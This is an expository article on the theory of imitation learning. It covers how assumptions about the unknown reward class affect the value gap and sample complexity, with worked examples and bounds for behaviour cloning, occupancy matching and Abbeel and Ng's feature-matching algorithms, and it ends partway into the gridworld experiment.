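# Reward class assumptions in imitation learning

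## Unknown rewards, reward classes and the value gap

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert at work. The expert may be a person driving a car, an existing controller that flies a drone, or a large language model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Its main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward function, which is a rule that gives each action in each situation a score. The program tries to maximise this score by trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that such rules are hard to write. A program can exploit a badly written rule in unintended ways, and trial and error can be costly or dangerous on a real machine.

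Learning from recordings of an expert spares the engineer from writing a reward function, but users will still judge the trained program by some standard, such as whether a drive is smooth or a proof is correct. This standard is the true reward. The learner never observes it, but its form may be partly known. For example, it may depend only on whether the final answer is correct, or it may be a weighted sum of speed and comfort. Such knowledge can change how closely the learner has to copy the expert and how many recordings it needs.

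### States, policies and value

Theorists usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It runs for a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. At each step the environment is in some state (for a car, its position and speed and the traffic around it) and the program chooses an action. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The demonstrations record the states and actions from runs of the expert's policy, but not the rewards. The expert's policy need not be the best possible.

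Let r(h, s, a) be the reward for action a in state s at step h, a number between 0 and 1. The value V(π, r) of a policy π is the total reward it collects over the H steps, averaged over all the randomness in the task and in the policy. It lies between 0 and H. With r* for the true reward, the value gap is

V(expert, r*) − V(learner, r*).

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call the same quantity the imitation gap. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) note in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that it can be negative, because a learner may do better than its expert. The usual aim, which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) state in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, is a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Sample complexity is the number of demonstrations, or of interactions with the environment, needed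 to achieve this. Halving ε quadruples that number if it grows as 1/ε², which theorists call a slow rate, and doubles it if it grows as 1/ε, a fast rate.

Much of the theory concerns single-step tasks, called contextual bandits. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, model question answering this way, with the question as the state (or context) and the complete answer as one action. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a policy's value is its accuracy. They observe that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and that a learner needs to produce only one. The learner can therefore achieve a small value gap without reproducing the expert's habits.

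The learner often cannot identify the true reward. Gammelli and colleagues call recovering a reward from behaviour an ill-posed problem, since many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. But the learner does not need to know which candidate reward is the true one if its policy scores well under all of them.

To compare policies across many candidate rewards, it helps to separate behaviour from scoring. The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability, for each step h, that the policy is in state s and takes action a. Write e(h, s, a) for the expert's occupancy measure and l(h, s, a) for the learner's. Then for any reward r,

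V(expert, r) − V(learner, r) = Σ [e(h, s, a) − l(h, s, a)] · r(h, s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The bracket contains only behaviour, about which demonstrations carry information. The reward enters as a set of weights on the differences.

### The worst case over a reward class

A reward class R is a set of reward functions that the learner knows in advance. Reward realizability is the assumption that r* belongs to R. For driving, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests a class that includes functions rewarding the driver for staying near the centre of the lane and obeying speed limits. For question answering, Joshi and colleagues propose a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. The class contains one reward function for every setting of the network's weights. If the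 network has N weights of 32 bits each, the class is finite and the logarithm of its size is at most 32N.

Reward realizability gives the learner something to work with, because r* is now one candidate among those in R, and the largest gap over all candidates cannot be smaller than the gap for any one of them:

V(expert, r*) − V(learner, r*) ≤ max over r in R of [V(expert, r) − V(learner, r)].

(For an infinite class, "max" means the least upper bound.) The right-hand side is the worst-case gap over the class. It does not contain r*, so a learner can try to reduce it without seeing a reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks the policy that minimises the gap and an opponent picks the reward in R that maximises it. A learner that can play the expert's policy can keep the gap at zero, whichever reward the opponent picks, by copying the expert exactly.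 If r* lies outside R, the inequality does not apply and the guarantee is lost.

Adding rewards to the class can raise the maximum value gap but never lower it, because the original rewards are still included. A policy that is good enough for a broad class is therefore good enough for every narrower class inside it, but a policy that is good enough for a narrow class may not be good enough for a broader one. Not knowing the reward thus makes the learner's task measurably harder.

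It also makes the data go less far. The learner does not have the expert's occupancy measure, only the frequencies in a finite set of demonstrations. Write V̂(expert, r) for the expert's value computed from those frequencies. For each reward the gap splits into two parts,

[V(expert, r) − V̂(expert, r)] + [V̂(expert, r) − V(learner, r)],

an estimation error and a gap between the learner and the recordings. The learner can work on the gap to the recordings, but only more demonstrations reduce the estimation error, and that error has to be small for every reward in the class together. A proof in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the largest such error over the class for this reason, and writes it as a difference of occupancy measures weighted by the reward.

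A small worst-case gap is sufficient but not necessary for a small value gap, so it may be more than the user of the program needs. Chakraborty and Ma separate two requirements. Under what they call standard evaluation, someone fixes one reward in R before training and hides it from the learner, which has to do well on that reward. Under robust evaluation, one learned policy has to do well on every reward in R at once. Suppose a class has 100 rewards, and for each of them a learning method fails on 1 per cent of the possible sets of demonstrations. That may be acceptable under standard evaluation. But if no two rewards share a failing set, every set produces a policy that fails on some reward, and the method never passes the robust test.

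### Total variation and a two-action example

Suppose that the learner knows nothing about the reward except that it lies between 0 and 1. The class then contains every such function, and the most damaging one is easy to find: it gives 1 wherever the expert's occupancy exceeds the learner's and 0 everywhere else. At each step the worst-case gap is then the sum of the positive differences e − l. Since both occupancy measures add up to 1 at each step, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones come to half the sum of all absolute differences:

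½ Σ |e(h, s, a) − l(h, s, a)|, summed over states and actions.

This is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's behaviour at step h, and the worst-case gap is the sum of these distances over the H steps. The gap is zero only if, at every step, the learner takes every action in every state exactly as often as the expert does. When nothing is known about the reward, guaranteeing a small worst-case gap therefore means guaranteeing that the learner copies the expert closely.

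A task with one state, one step and two actions shows how much a narrower class can relax this. The expert picks a or b with probability ½ each. The learner always picks a. The expert's value is ½r(a) + ½r(b) and the learner's is r(a), so the gap under any reward is

½ [r(b) − r(a)].

| Rewards in the class | Worst reward for this learner | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any values between 0 and 1 | r(a) = 0, r(b) = 1 | 0.5 |
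| One action earns 1 and the other 0 | r(a) = 0, r(b) = 1 | 0.5 |
| r(a) and r(b) differ by at most 0.2 | b earns 0.2 more than a | 0.1 |
| r(a) and r(b) are equal | All are equally bad | 0 |
| a earns at least 0.2 more than b | a earns exactly 0.2 more | −0.1 |

Every row compares the same two policies, which have a total variation distance of 0.5. Only the assumption about the reward changes. If a and b are two correct ways of writing the same proof, the learner loses no reward by always choosing the same one, and more demonstrations to estimate how often the expert chooses each would not increase its reward.

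The class with two rewards is as demanding here as the infinite class of all rewards. The worst-case gap depends on whether the class contains a reward that penalises this difference in behaviour. The number of rewards matters for the estimation error, which has to be small for every reward in the class.

### Integral probability metrics

Total variation is one of a family of distances called integral probability metrics. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) defines such a metric between two distributions P and Q as the largest absolute difference between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all functions f in some class. If the functions are rewards and the distributions are occupancy measures, this is nearly the worst-case gap. The paper defines total variation using functions between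 −1 and 1, which gives twice the value that rewards between 0 and 1 give. The results of Swamy and colleagues differ from results on the scale used here by the same factor, because their rewards run from −1 to 1.

Other function classes give other distances, and each class corresponds to an assumption about the reward. The class of functions whose slope is at most 1 gives the Wasserstein distance and assumes that similar actions earn similar rewards. Suppose an expert always steers at 10 degrees and a learner always at 10.1. If any reward between 0 and 1 is possible, the worst-case gap at each step is 1, because the reward might be 1 at exactly 10 degrees and 0 elsewhere. If the reward can change by at most 1 per degree, the gap is at most 0.1.

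The choice of reward class also determines whether the learner can estimate the distance from samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the natural estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge to the true value as data accumulate, whereas the natural estimate of total variation may not. In the steering example, a finite set of recordings contains finitely many angles, and a policy that spreads its choices smoothly over a continuous range has zero probability of choosing any of them. Even a learner with exactly the expert's policy would therefore be at the maximum total variation distance from the recordings, however many there were.

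The word "nearly" is needed above because the definition takes an absolute value. This makes no difference if the class contains −f whenever it contains f, as Swamy and colleagues assume of theirs, or if the class is all rewards between 0 and 1, where replacing r by 1 − r reverses the sign of the gap. But for the class in the last row of the table, the absolute value turns a worst-case gap of −0.1 into a distance of 0.5, because the distance also counts differences in the learner's favour. A learner that knows which of two actions is better loses the benefit of that knowledge if it minimises a symmetric distance.

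### Knowledge of the expert and of the dynamics

A learner may have prior knowledge about the reward, the expert's policy or the dynamics. Results that look contradictory often rest on different assumptions about the last two.

Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions. Under their Reward Class Assumption, r* belongs to a known class and the expert's policy is arbitrary, while under their Demonstrator Class Assumption, the expert's policy belongs to a known class and the reward is arbitrary. The second, policy realizability, supports the standard guarantees for behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning. In the two-action task, suppose the expert can only be "always a", "always b" or "each half the time". One recording of a and one of b then show that the expert's policy is "each half the time", and the learner can copy it without knowing the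 reward. Some analyses make both kinds of assumption. In one setting in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022), the expert follows a linear rule in known features and, as a separate condition, the reward is linear in known features.

Policy realizability can fail for ordinary reasons. In an example from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, a human driver at a junction reads hand gestures that the car's sensors cannot recognise. Their policy class is the set of policies that the learner can execute, so it does not contain the human's policy.

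A learner may also know that the expert is optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher value under r*. In the two-action task, if an optimal expert takes both actions, then r*(a) = r*(b) and the gap is zero, even if the reward class contains every function between 0 and 1. Many expert policies can still be optimal under a single reward function. If a question has ten correct answers, an optimal expert could draw evenly from any non-empty subset of them, which gives 1,023 policies without counting those with unequal probabilities.

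Knowledge of the dynamics matters once a task has more than one step. If the dynamics are known, the learner can compute the occupancy measure of any policy. If they are unknown but the learner can act in the environment, it can estimate the occupancy measure by running the policy and counting visits. Without either, the learner has only the recordings of the expert, which do not show where an action the expert never took would lead. Access to the expert is a separate assumption. In the interactive setting of Viano and colleagues, the learner chooses which states to visit and queries the expert for the action it would take there, still without seeing rewards.

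In a longer version of the two-action task, a and b earn the same reward at the first step, but b leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, while a leads to a state that gives none. The expert reaches the rewarding state half the time and the learner never does, so the value gap is (H − 1)/2, or 5 for a task of 11 steps. Knowing that a and b earn the same immediate reward made the learner's habit of always choosing a harmless in the one-step task, but that knowledge, though still correct, is not enough here. A class of value functions, which score an action by its immediate reward plus everything the expert would collect afterwards, would capture the difference, but specifying one depends on the reward, the expert and the dynamics together. Viano and colleagues point out that in one-step tasks, assuming that such a class contains the expert's value function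 is the same as assuming reward realizability. For longer tasks, they prove that reward realizability alone is in general not enough.

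## When any reward is possible and the learner must copy the expert

A learner that knows only the range of the reward can guarantee a small value gap only by copying the expert closely, through behaviour cloning or occupancy matching. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's action in each state, which matches the expert's visiting frequencies indirectly. Occupancy matching adjusts the policy until the learner's visiting frequencies match the expert's. This requires the learner to know the dynamics or be able to act in the environment.

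Both give the same result if they succeed completely. Dividing e(h, s, a) by its sum over all actions gives the probability that the expert chooses a in state s at step h. A policy with the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's policy in every state the expert reaches.

### Exact matching with an unrestricted cost class

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached this conclusion from inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward from the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, in tasks with no fixed end, where later costs count for less. Their procedure looks for the cost function that most favours the expert over the best competing policy, then finds the policy that does best under that cost. In both steps, every policy except the expert's earns credit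 for entropy, the randomness of its choices. If the cost may be any function of state and action, and complicated functions are not penalised, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

The proof treats the costs c(s, a) as Lagrange multipliers in the problem of finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. This problem has one constraint for every pair of state and action, and each constraint has a multiplier that sets the penalty for violating it. When every cost function is allowed, the multipliers can vary independently, so the learner cannot deviate from the expert's occupancy measure anywhere without a penalty. A narrower class restricts how the multipliers can vary, which leaves some deviations unpenalized.

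Ho and Ermon also explain why exact matching is undesirable in practice. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never occur in the recordings, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly would have to avoid all of them. Their practical algorithm instead puts a smooth penalty on differences between the learner's state-action frequencies and the recorded ones. Statisticians have separately studied how far the learner falls short because it has only a sample of the expert's behaviour, and their answers are most complete for tasks with a finite number of states.

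### Behaviour cloning and the missing mass

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, consider a task with S states and a learner that has N recordings of complete runs. The expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in any other. The first case is a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, so a single visit reveals that action. Behaviour cloning repeats the expert's action wherever the recordings show it and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

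All the error comes from states that the recordings lack. Their total probability under the expert's policy is called the missing mass. If the expert is in some state at step h with probability p, all N recordings miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N, so its expected contribution to the missing mass is

p(1 − p)^N.

A rare state contributes little because the learner seldom needs it, and a common state contributes little because some recording almost certainly contains it. The worst case is p = 1/(N + 1), and even there the contribution is below 4/(9N). Adding up S states and H steps, the chance that a run of the expert meets an unrecorded state anywhere is at most 4SH/(9N). Until that happens the learner does exactly what the expert does, and afterwards it can lose at most H. The value gap, averaged over the possible sets of recordings, is therefore at most

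4SH²/(9N).

With 50 states, 20 steps and 10,000 recordings, this comes to 0.89 out of a possible 20. It falls quickly as recordings are added and does not depend on the number of actions.

The factor of H² arises because the learner can make a mistake at any of H steps, and a single mistake can lose the reward from all the steps that remain. The literature calls this error compounding, and it was long unclear whether a cleverer method could avoid it. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that none can without further assumptions. In their hardest tasks, the expert's action returns the learner to a state drawn afresh from a fixed distribution, while any other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The distribution gives almost every state probability 1/(N + 1), the value that makes the missing mass largest. In a state that the demonstrations don't include, the learner can only guess, and after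 a wrong guess it gets no reward for the rest of the run. Any method has a gap of at least a constant times SH²/N on some such task, even if the method can query the expert during its own runs. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, point out that knowing the expert is optimal doesn't help either.

If the expert randomises, the natural extension is to play each action as often as it appears in the recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) bound the average gap of this policy by a constant times SH² log(N)/N. This bound is surprising because recorded frequencies approach the true ones slowly. With a single state and A actions, the total variation distance between them can be of order √(A/N).

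The two-action task from the previous section resolves the puzzle. If the learner picks b with its recorded frequency f rather than the expert's ½, the gap is (½ − f)[r(b) − r(a)]. With 100 recordings, f typically misses ½ by about 0.05, and for some reward the gap is then 0.05. But f is as likely to be too high as too low, so the average gap is zero for any reward fixed in advance. The fast rate for randomising experts applies to this average. A guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability has to allow for deviations of order 1/√N, so it has the slow rate.

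### How known dynamics help

A learner that knows the dynamics can plan its way back from a mistake, as a driver who has left the road can steer back to it. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to choose the policy whose occupancy measure comes closest to the recorded frequencies. For a deterministic expert, those frequencies are within a total variation distance of about √(S/N) of the true ones at each step, which gives a gap of order

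H√(S/N).

This bound grows only linearly with the horizon, but it shrinks slowly as N grows. Ignoring constants, it equals cloning's SH²/N when N = SH², where both are 1. With more recordings, cloning has the better guarantee.

The slow rate is a real defect of the method. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* gives a task with two states and two actions in which matching recorded frequencies loses on the order of H/√N with constant probability. The expert always takes the same action, which leads to either state with equal probability. It then stays in that state for the rest of the run, and only one of the states gives a reward. If the unrewarded state happens to make up 55 per cent of the recordings, the learner can match that figure only by sometimes taking the action the expert never took, so it does this and ends up in the unrewarded state too often. Behaviour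 cloning would solve this task after a few recordings.

An algorithm called MIMIC-MD, from the 2020 paper, combines the two approaches. It splits the recordings into halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. Since it knows the dynamics, it can compute exactly how often the expert's runs pass through each state without ever leaving this copied region. Only the runs that leave the region need estimating, and the second half of the recordings serves for that. By step h these runs have a total probability of at most about Sh/N, so the error in the estimated frequencies falls from √(S/N) to

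√(S/N) · √(Sh/N) = S√h/N.

Summing over the steps gives a gap of order SH^1.5/N. Replay estimation extends the idea to tasks with too many states to list. It runs the cloned policy in a simulator to produce extra recordings, and gives them more weight where the cloned policy is likely to agree with the expert's.

| Learner's information | Expert | Method | Gap, up to constants | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
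| Recordings | Deterministic | Behaviour cloning | SH²/N | SH²/N for any method |
| Recordings | May randomise | Playing recorded action frequencies | SH² log(N)/N on average | SH²/N for any method |
| Recordings and dynamics | Deterministic | Matching recorded occupancy | H√(S/N) | H/√N for this method |
| Recordings and dynamics | Deterministic | MIMIC-MD | SH^1.5/N | H^1.5/N for any method, if S is at least 3 |

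The lower bound in the last row comes from the 2021 paper. In its hardest task, the expert reaches a fork with probability about 1/N at each step, and its choice there decides whether the run reaches a rewarded state. Many of these choices are missing from the recorded demonstrations. Each missing choice changes the probability of reaching the rewarded state by about 1/N. These effects partly cancel, so the total uncertainty from H missing choices is about √H/N. Summing this over all the steps at which the rewarded state gives reward yields H^1.5/N.

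In this setting, knowing that the expert is optimal does help. If only one branch of the fork leads to reward, an optimal expert always takes it, so one recorded choice is enough to learn what the expert does there. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the last step, Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) achieve a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithms, with no dependence on the horizon H. Without the optimality assumption, the gap is at least of order √H/N.

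### From the number of states to the size of a policy class

Bounds that grow with the number of states, S, are of little use for a language model, whose state is the whole text so far. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) replaces S with the size of a policy class Π that contains the expert's policy. The learner picks the policy in Π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by minimising the log-loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded states and actions.

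They measure its error on whole runs. If P and Q are the probabilities that two policies give to each possible run x, the squared Hellinger distance is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the learner and the expert is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/N.

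The logarithm comes from a short argument about likelihoods. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a version that uses Markov's inequality and a union bound. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the dynamics' probabilities for the states. When the learner compares two policies on the same run, the dynamics cancel, so it does not need to know them. If a policy is at distance D from the expert's, we can divide its probability for a recorded run by the expert's probability for that run. The square root of this ratio averages 1 − D. Over N independent recordings, the product of these square roots averages (1 − D)^N, which is at most e^(−ND). By Markov's inequality, the chance that this policy fits the recordings at least as well as the expert's is also at most e^(−ND). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy at distance D or more does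 so is at most |Π|e^(−ND). Setting this equal to δ gives D = ln(|Π|/δ)/N.

How much reward the learner can lose at a given distance from the expert depends on whether the expert randomises. Suppose a task has one step and D = 0.005. If the expert always picks a, the learner picks something else about 1 per cent of the time. If the expert picks a and b equally often, the learner may pick one of them 60 per cent of the time, a total variation distance of 0.1. Let B be the largest total reward that a run can earn. The reward gap for a deterministic expert is then at most of order B·D, which gives the fast rate B log|Π|/N. For a randomising expert it is of order B√D, which gives the slow rate B√(log|Π|/N).

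The horizon H does not appear explicitly in either expression, but B and log|Π| can both depend on it. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then B = H. If the class contains every deterministic policy that can use a different rule at each step, it has A^(SH) members, so log|Π| = SH log A. The bound is then SH² log(A)/N, which matches the rate for finite state spaces up to the factor log A. Using the same rule at every step removes one factor of H. The other is removed if the total reward does not grow with the length of the task, for instance when a proof is scored 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. A language model that uses one set of weights for every word of such a proof meets both conditions, so longer proofs do not by themselves require more demonstrations.

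The policy class narrows down what the learner has to copy, but the learner must still copy the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates that the distance between two policies bounds their difference in reward, and that for any two policies some reward function makes this difference as large as the bound allows, up to constants.

For infinite policy classes, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states a version of the result that replaces |Π| with the number of policies needed to closely approximate all the others. For a model with d adjustable parameters, the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to d. Continuous actions are harder to handle because the learner may never match the expert exactly, as in the steering example, where the learner steers 10.1 degrees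 and the expert steers 10. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a 2025 result that log-loss cannot provide a guarantee for deterministic experts of this kind.

Sriraman and colleagues study an expert whose recorded actions are sometimes replaced by noise, while the learner must still perform as well as the clean expert. If noise replaces 10 per cent of actions, only about 0.5 per cent of 50-step recordings are free of it. They prove that the number of recordings required grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows how the noise arises. If the learner can query the noisy expert along its own runs, the number grows only polynomially.

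### Estimating the expert's value for every reward

Matching frequencies, MIMIC-MD and Ho and Ermon's method all follow one template, which the 2021 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues makes explicit. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, so that it can compute V(π, r) for any policy and any reward. What it lacks is the expert's value. Let Ṽ(expert, r) be an estimate of that value from the recordings, and let the learner choose the policy that minimises

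max over r in R of [Ṽ(expert, r) − V(π, r)].

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, this maximum is at most ε for the expert's own policy. The learner's policy is at least as good by this measure, so its maximum is also at most ε. Replacing the estimates with the true values adds at most another ε, so the value gap is at most 2ε under every reward in the class, including r*.

Imitation is thus no harder than estimating the expert's value for all rewards at once, apart from the factor of 2. The paper also proves a partial converse for classes that contain 1 − r whenever they contain r. A learner whose gap is small under both rewards has nearly the same value as the expert under r, because replacing r with 1 − r reverses the sign of the gap. The learned policy's value is then an estimate of the expert's value, so no learner can imitate the expert well when that value is impossible to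 estimate.

The argument works for any class R, which makes it possible to see what a finite class changes. Estimate the expert's value under r by the average total reward that the N recorded runs would have earned under r. Each total lies between 0 and H, so by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate misses by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²/H²). A union bound multiplies this by the number of rewards. All |R| estimates are therefore within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

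N ≥ H² ln(2|R|/δ) / (2ε²).

For a one-step task with 1,000 candidate rewards, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, dividing the logarithm of 40,000 (about 10.6) by 0.005 gives about 2,100 demonstrations for a value gap of at most 0.1. A million candidates would need about 3,500. These figures do not depend on the number of states (here, contexts such as questions). If there are a million equally likely contexts, 2,100 demonstrations show the learner how the expert acts in about 0.2 per cent of them. For the rest, the learner relies on the candidate rewards, which score actions in every context, and on knowing how often each context occurs. When H = 1, knowing the dynamics means knowing these frequencies.

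The same calculation explains the √(S/N) in occupancy matching. A deterministic expert takes one action in each of the S contexts, so only the rewards of those S actions affect its value. The estimation error is largest when each of these rewards is 0 or 1, and there are 2^S such combinations. Replacing |R| with 2^S makes the logarithm about 0.7S, so the learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to S/ε².

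The table gives the number of demonstrations each argument requires for a gap of 0.1 in a one-step task with a deterministic expert. The comparison is rough because the figures for cloning are for the average gap, while the others are for achieving the gap with 95 per cent probability.

| Contexts | Cloning, any reward | Matching recorded occupancy, any reward | 1,000 candidate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
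| 100 | 440 | 14,600 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 44,000 | 1.4 million | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 million | 139 million | 2,100 |

With a hundred contexts, the learner does best to ignore the candidate rewards and copy the expert, but with a million, using the finite class takes about 2,000 times fewer demonstrations than cloning. By the 2020 lower bound for known dynamics, every method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of contexts if any reward is possible, so this saving does not come from a weak analysis of cloning. A finite class can therefore make a task learnable when copying would require too many demonstrations.

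The finite-class bound shrinks slowly as demonstrations are added, however, so a stricter target changes the comparison. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 212,000 demonstrations with 1,000 candidate rewards, while cloning over a hundred contexts takes 4,400. By these calculations, knowledge of the expert's policy helps more than knowledge of the reward. If the learner instead has 1,000 candidate policies, including the deterministic expert's, then by the likelihood argument about 200 demonstrations reduce the gap to 0.1, regardless of the reward or the number of contexts.

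## Rewards that are linear in known features

An engineer who cannot write a reward function for driving can often still list what it should depend on, such as collisions, speed and the choice of lane. The hard part is deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this partial knowledge into a reward class. The learner knows k features φ₁, …, φₖ, each of which gives every state a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that

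r*(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

for some unknown weights. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

### Matching k numbers

Abbeel and Ng's tasks have no fixed end. A reward earned t steps into a run counts γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so no run can earn more than T = 1/(1 − γ) in total. T plays the part of the horizon H, and is 100 when γ = 0.99. The feature expectation μᵢ(π) is the discounted total of feature i over a run of policy π, averaged over runs. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is the same weighted sum of feature expectations, and the value gap is

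V(expert, r*) − V(learner, r*) = Σ wᵢ [μᵢ(expert) − μᵢ(learner)].

A learner that matches these k numbers therefore has a gap of zero under every reward in the class. If the two lists of numbers are a Euclidean distance ε apart, the gap is at most ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gap is largest when all the weight is on the feature whose expectation differs most between the two policies, so the worst-case gap over the class equals that difference.

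Matching the expert's feature expectations is much easier than matching its occupancy measure. Take a three-lane road and two features, one for being in the left lane and one for being in the right. In every drive the expert spends 20 per cent of the (discounted) time in the left lane, 20 per cent in the middle and 60 per cent in the right. A learner could draw a lane at random with the same probabilities before setting off, and stay in it. The expert changes lane in every drive and the learner never does, but both have the same value under any reward that is linear in the two features. The engineer has to include a feature for lane changes if they matter to the passengers.

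### The max-margin and projection algorithms

Abbeel and Ng also draw one policy from a mixture at the start of each run and follow it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, so the learner can match the expert's feature expectations by combining policies that are individually unlike the expert's. To find these policies, the learner needs an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, which it gets by averaging over the recordings. It also needs a reinforcement learning method that returns the best policy for any given reward weights, which requires known dynamics or a simulator. The max-margin algorithm then works as follows.

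1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves to separate two groups of points. Here the groups are the expert's point and the points of the policies found so far. The margin t is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of those policies.

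When the algorithm stops, every choice of weights has at least one policy in the collection that does at most ε worse than the expert. This holds for the true reward too, but the algorithm does not identify which policy it is. The designer can choose one by inspecting at most k + 1 candidates. Alternatively, the learner can use the mixture of policies closest to the expert, whose value is within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class.

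On the three-lane road, we can write each policy's feature expectations as the shares of time it spends in the left and right lanes, in that order. The expert's feature expectations are then (0.2, 0.6). Suppose the first policy stays in the middle lane, so its feature expectations are (0, 0).

| Policies found so far | Nearest mixture | Distance to expert | Next weights reward | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
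| Middle | (0, 0) | 0.63 | Right lane three times as much as left | Stay right |
| Middle, right | (0, 0.6) | 0.20 | Left lane only | Stay left |
| Middle, right, left | (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | None needed | None needed |

The last weights reward only the left lane, although the expert spends three times as long in the right lane. These weights direct the search towards whatever the collection still lacks, so they are not an estimate of what the expert wants.

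The projection algorithm avoids the quadratic program. It keeps a single current point, which begins at the first policy's feature expectations. The next weights are the expert's point minus the current point. After finding the best policy for those weights, the learner moves the current point along the line toward the new policy's point, stopping where it is nearest the expert's. In the lane example, the algorithm takes the same first two steps, but because it cannot reweight the earlier policies separately, its distance from the expert then shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10 and then 0.08 instead of dropping to zero.

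### Bounds on iterations and demonstrations

Both algorithms make guaranteed progress for a geometric reason. Suppose the current point is at distance t from the expert's. The new policy scores highest in the direction of the expert's point, and the expert's own policy was among those available, so the new point lies at least as far in that direction as the expert's. It may also lie off to one side, but not by more than T√k, because all feature expectations lie in a cube with sides of length T. Moving along the line to the new point therefore multiplies the distance by at most

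√(kT² / (kT² + t²)).

Reducing the distance from its largest possible value, T√k, to ε takes a number of iterations of order

(kT²/ε²) · log(kT/ε).

Abbeel and Ng also show how many demonstrations are enough for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

(2kT²/ε²) · ln(2k/δ).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of recordings needed to estimate every feature expectation to within ε/(2√k). The Euclidean error of the whole list is then at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the algorithm's error in matching those estimates.

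Neither bound depends on the number of states. With 64 features, a target gap of 10 per cent of T and δ = 0.05, the second bound is about 100,000 demonstrations, whether the task has a thousand states or a billion. The number of states still affects computing time, because each iteration requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

The figure of 100,000 is pessimistic because its factor of k comes from measuring the error as a Euclidean distance, while the worst-case gap depends only on the largest difference in any single feature expectation. A learner that minimised this largest difference would need to estimate each feature expectation only to within ε/2, which by the same calculation takes about 1,600 demonstrations. In this respect, the infinite class of linear rewards is no harder than a finite class of 2k rewards, each of which rewards or penalises one feature.

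The bounds depend on the number of features, k, rather than the number of states, which helps only when k is small. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state-action pair would make the class fully general, but k would then equal the number of such pairs, and the bounds would grow with the number of states.

### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells (16,384 states). The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of the time the move failed and it went in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature for each block. Each block had a 10 per cent chance of carrying a positive reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy.

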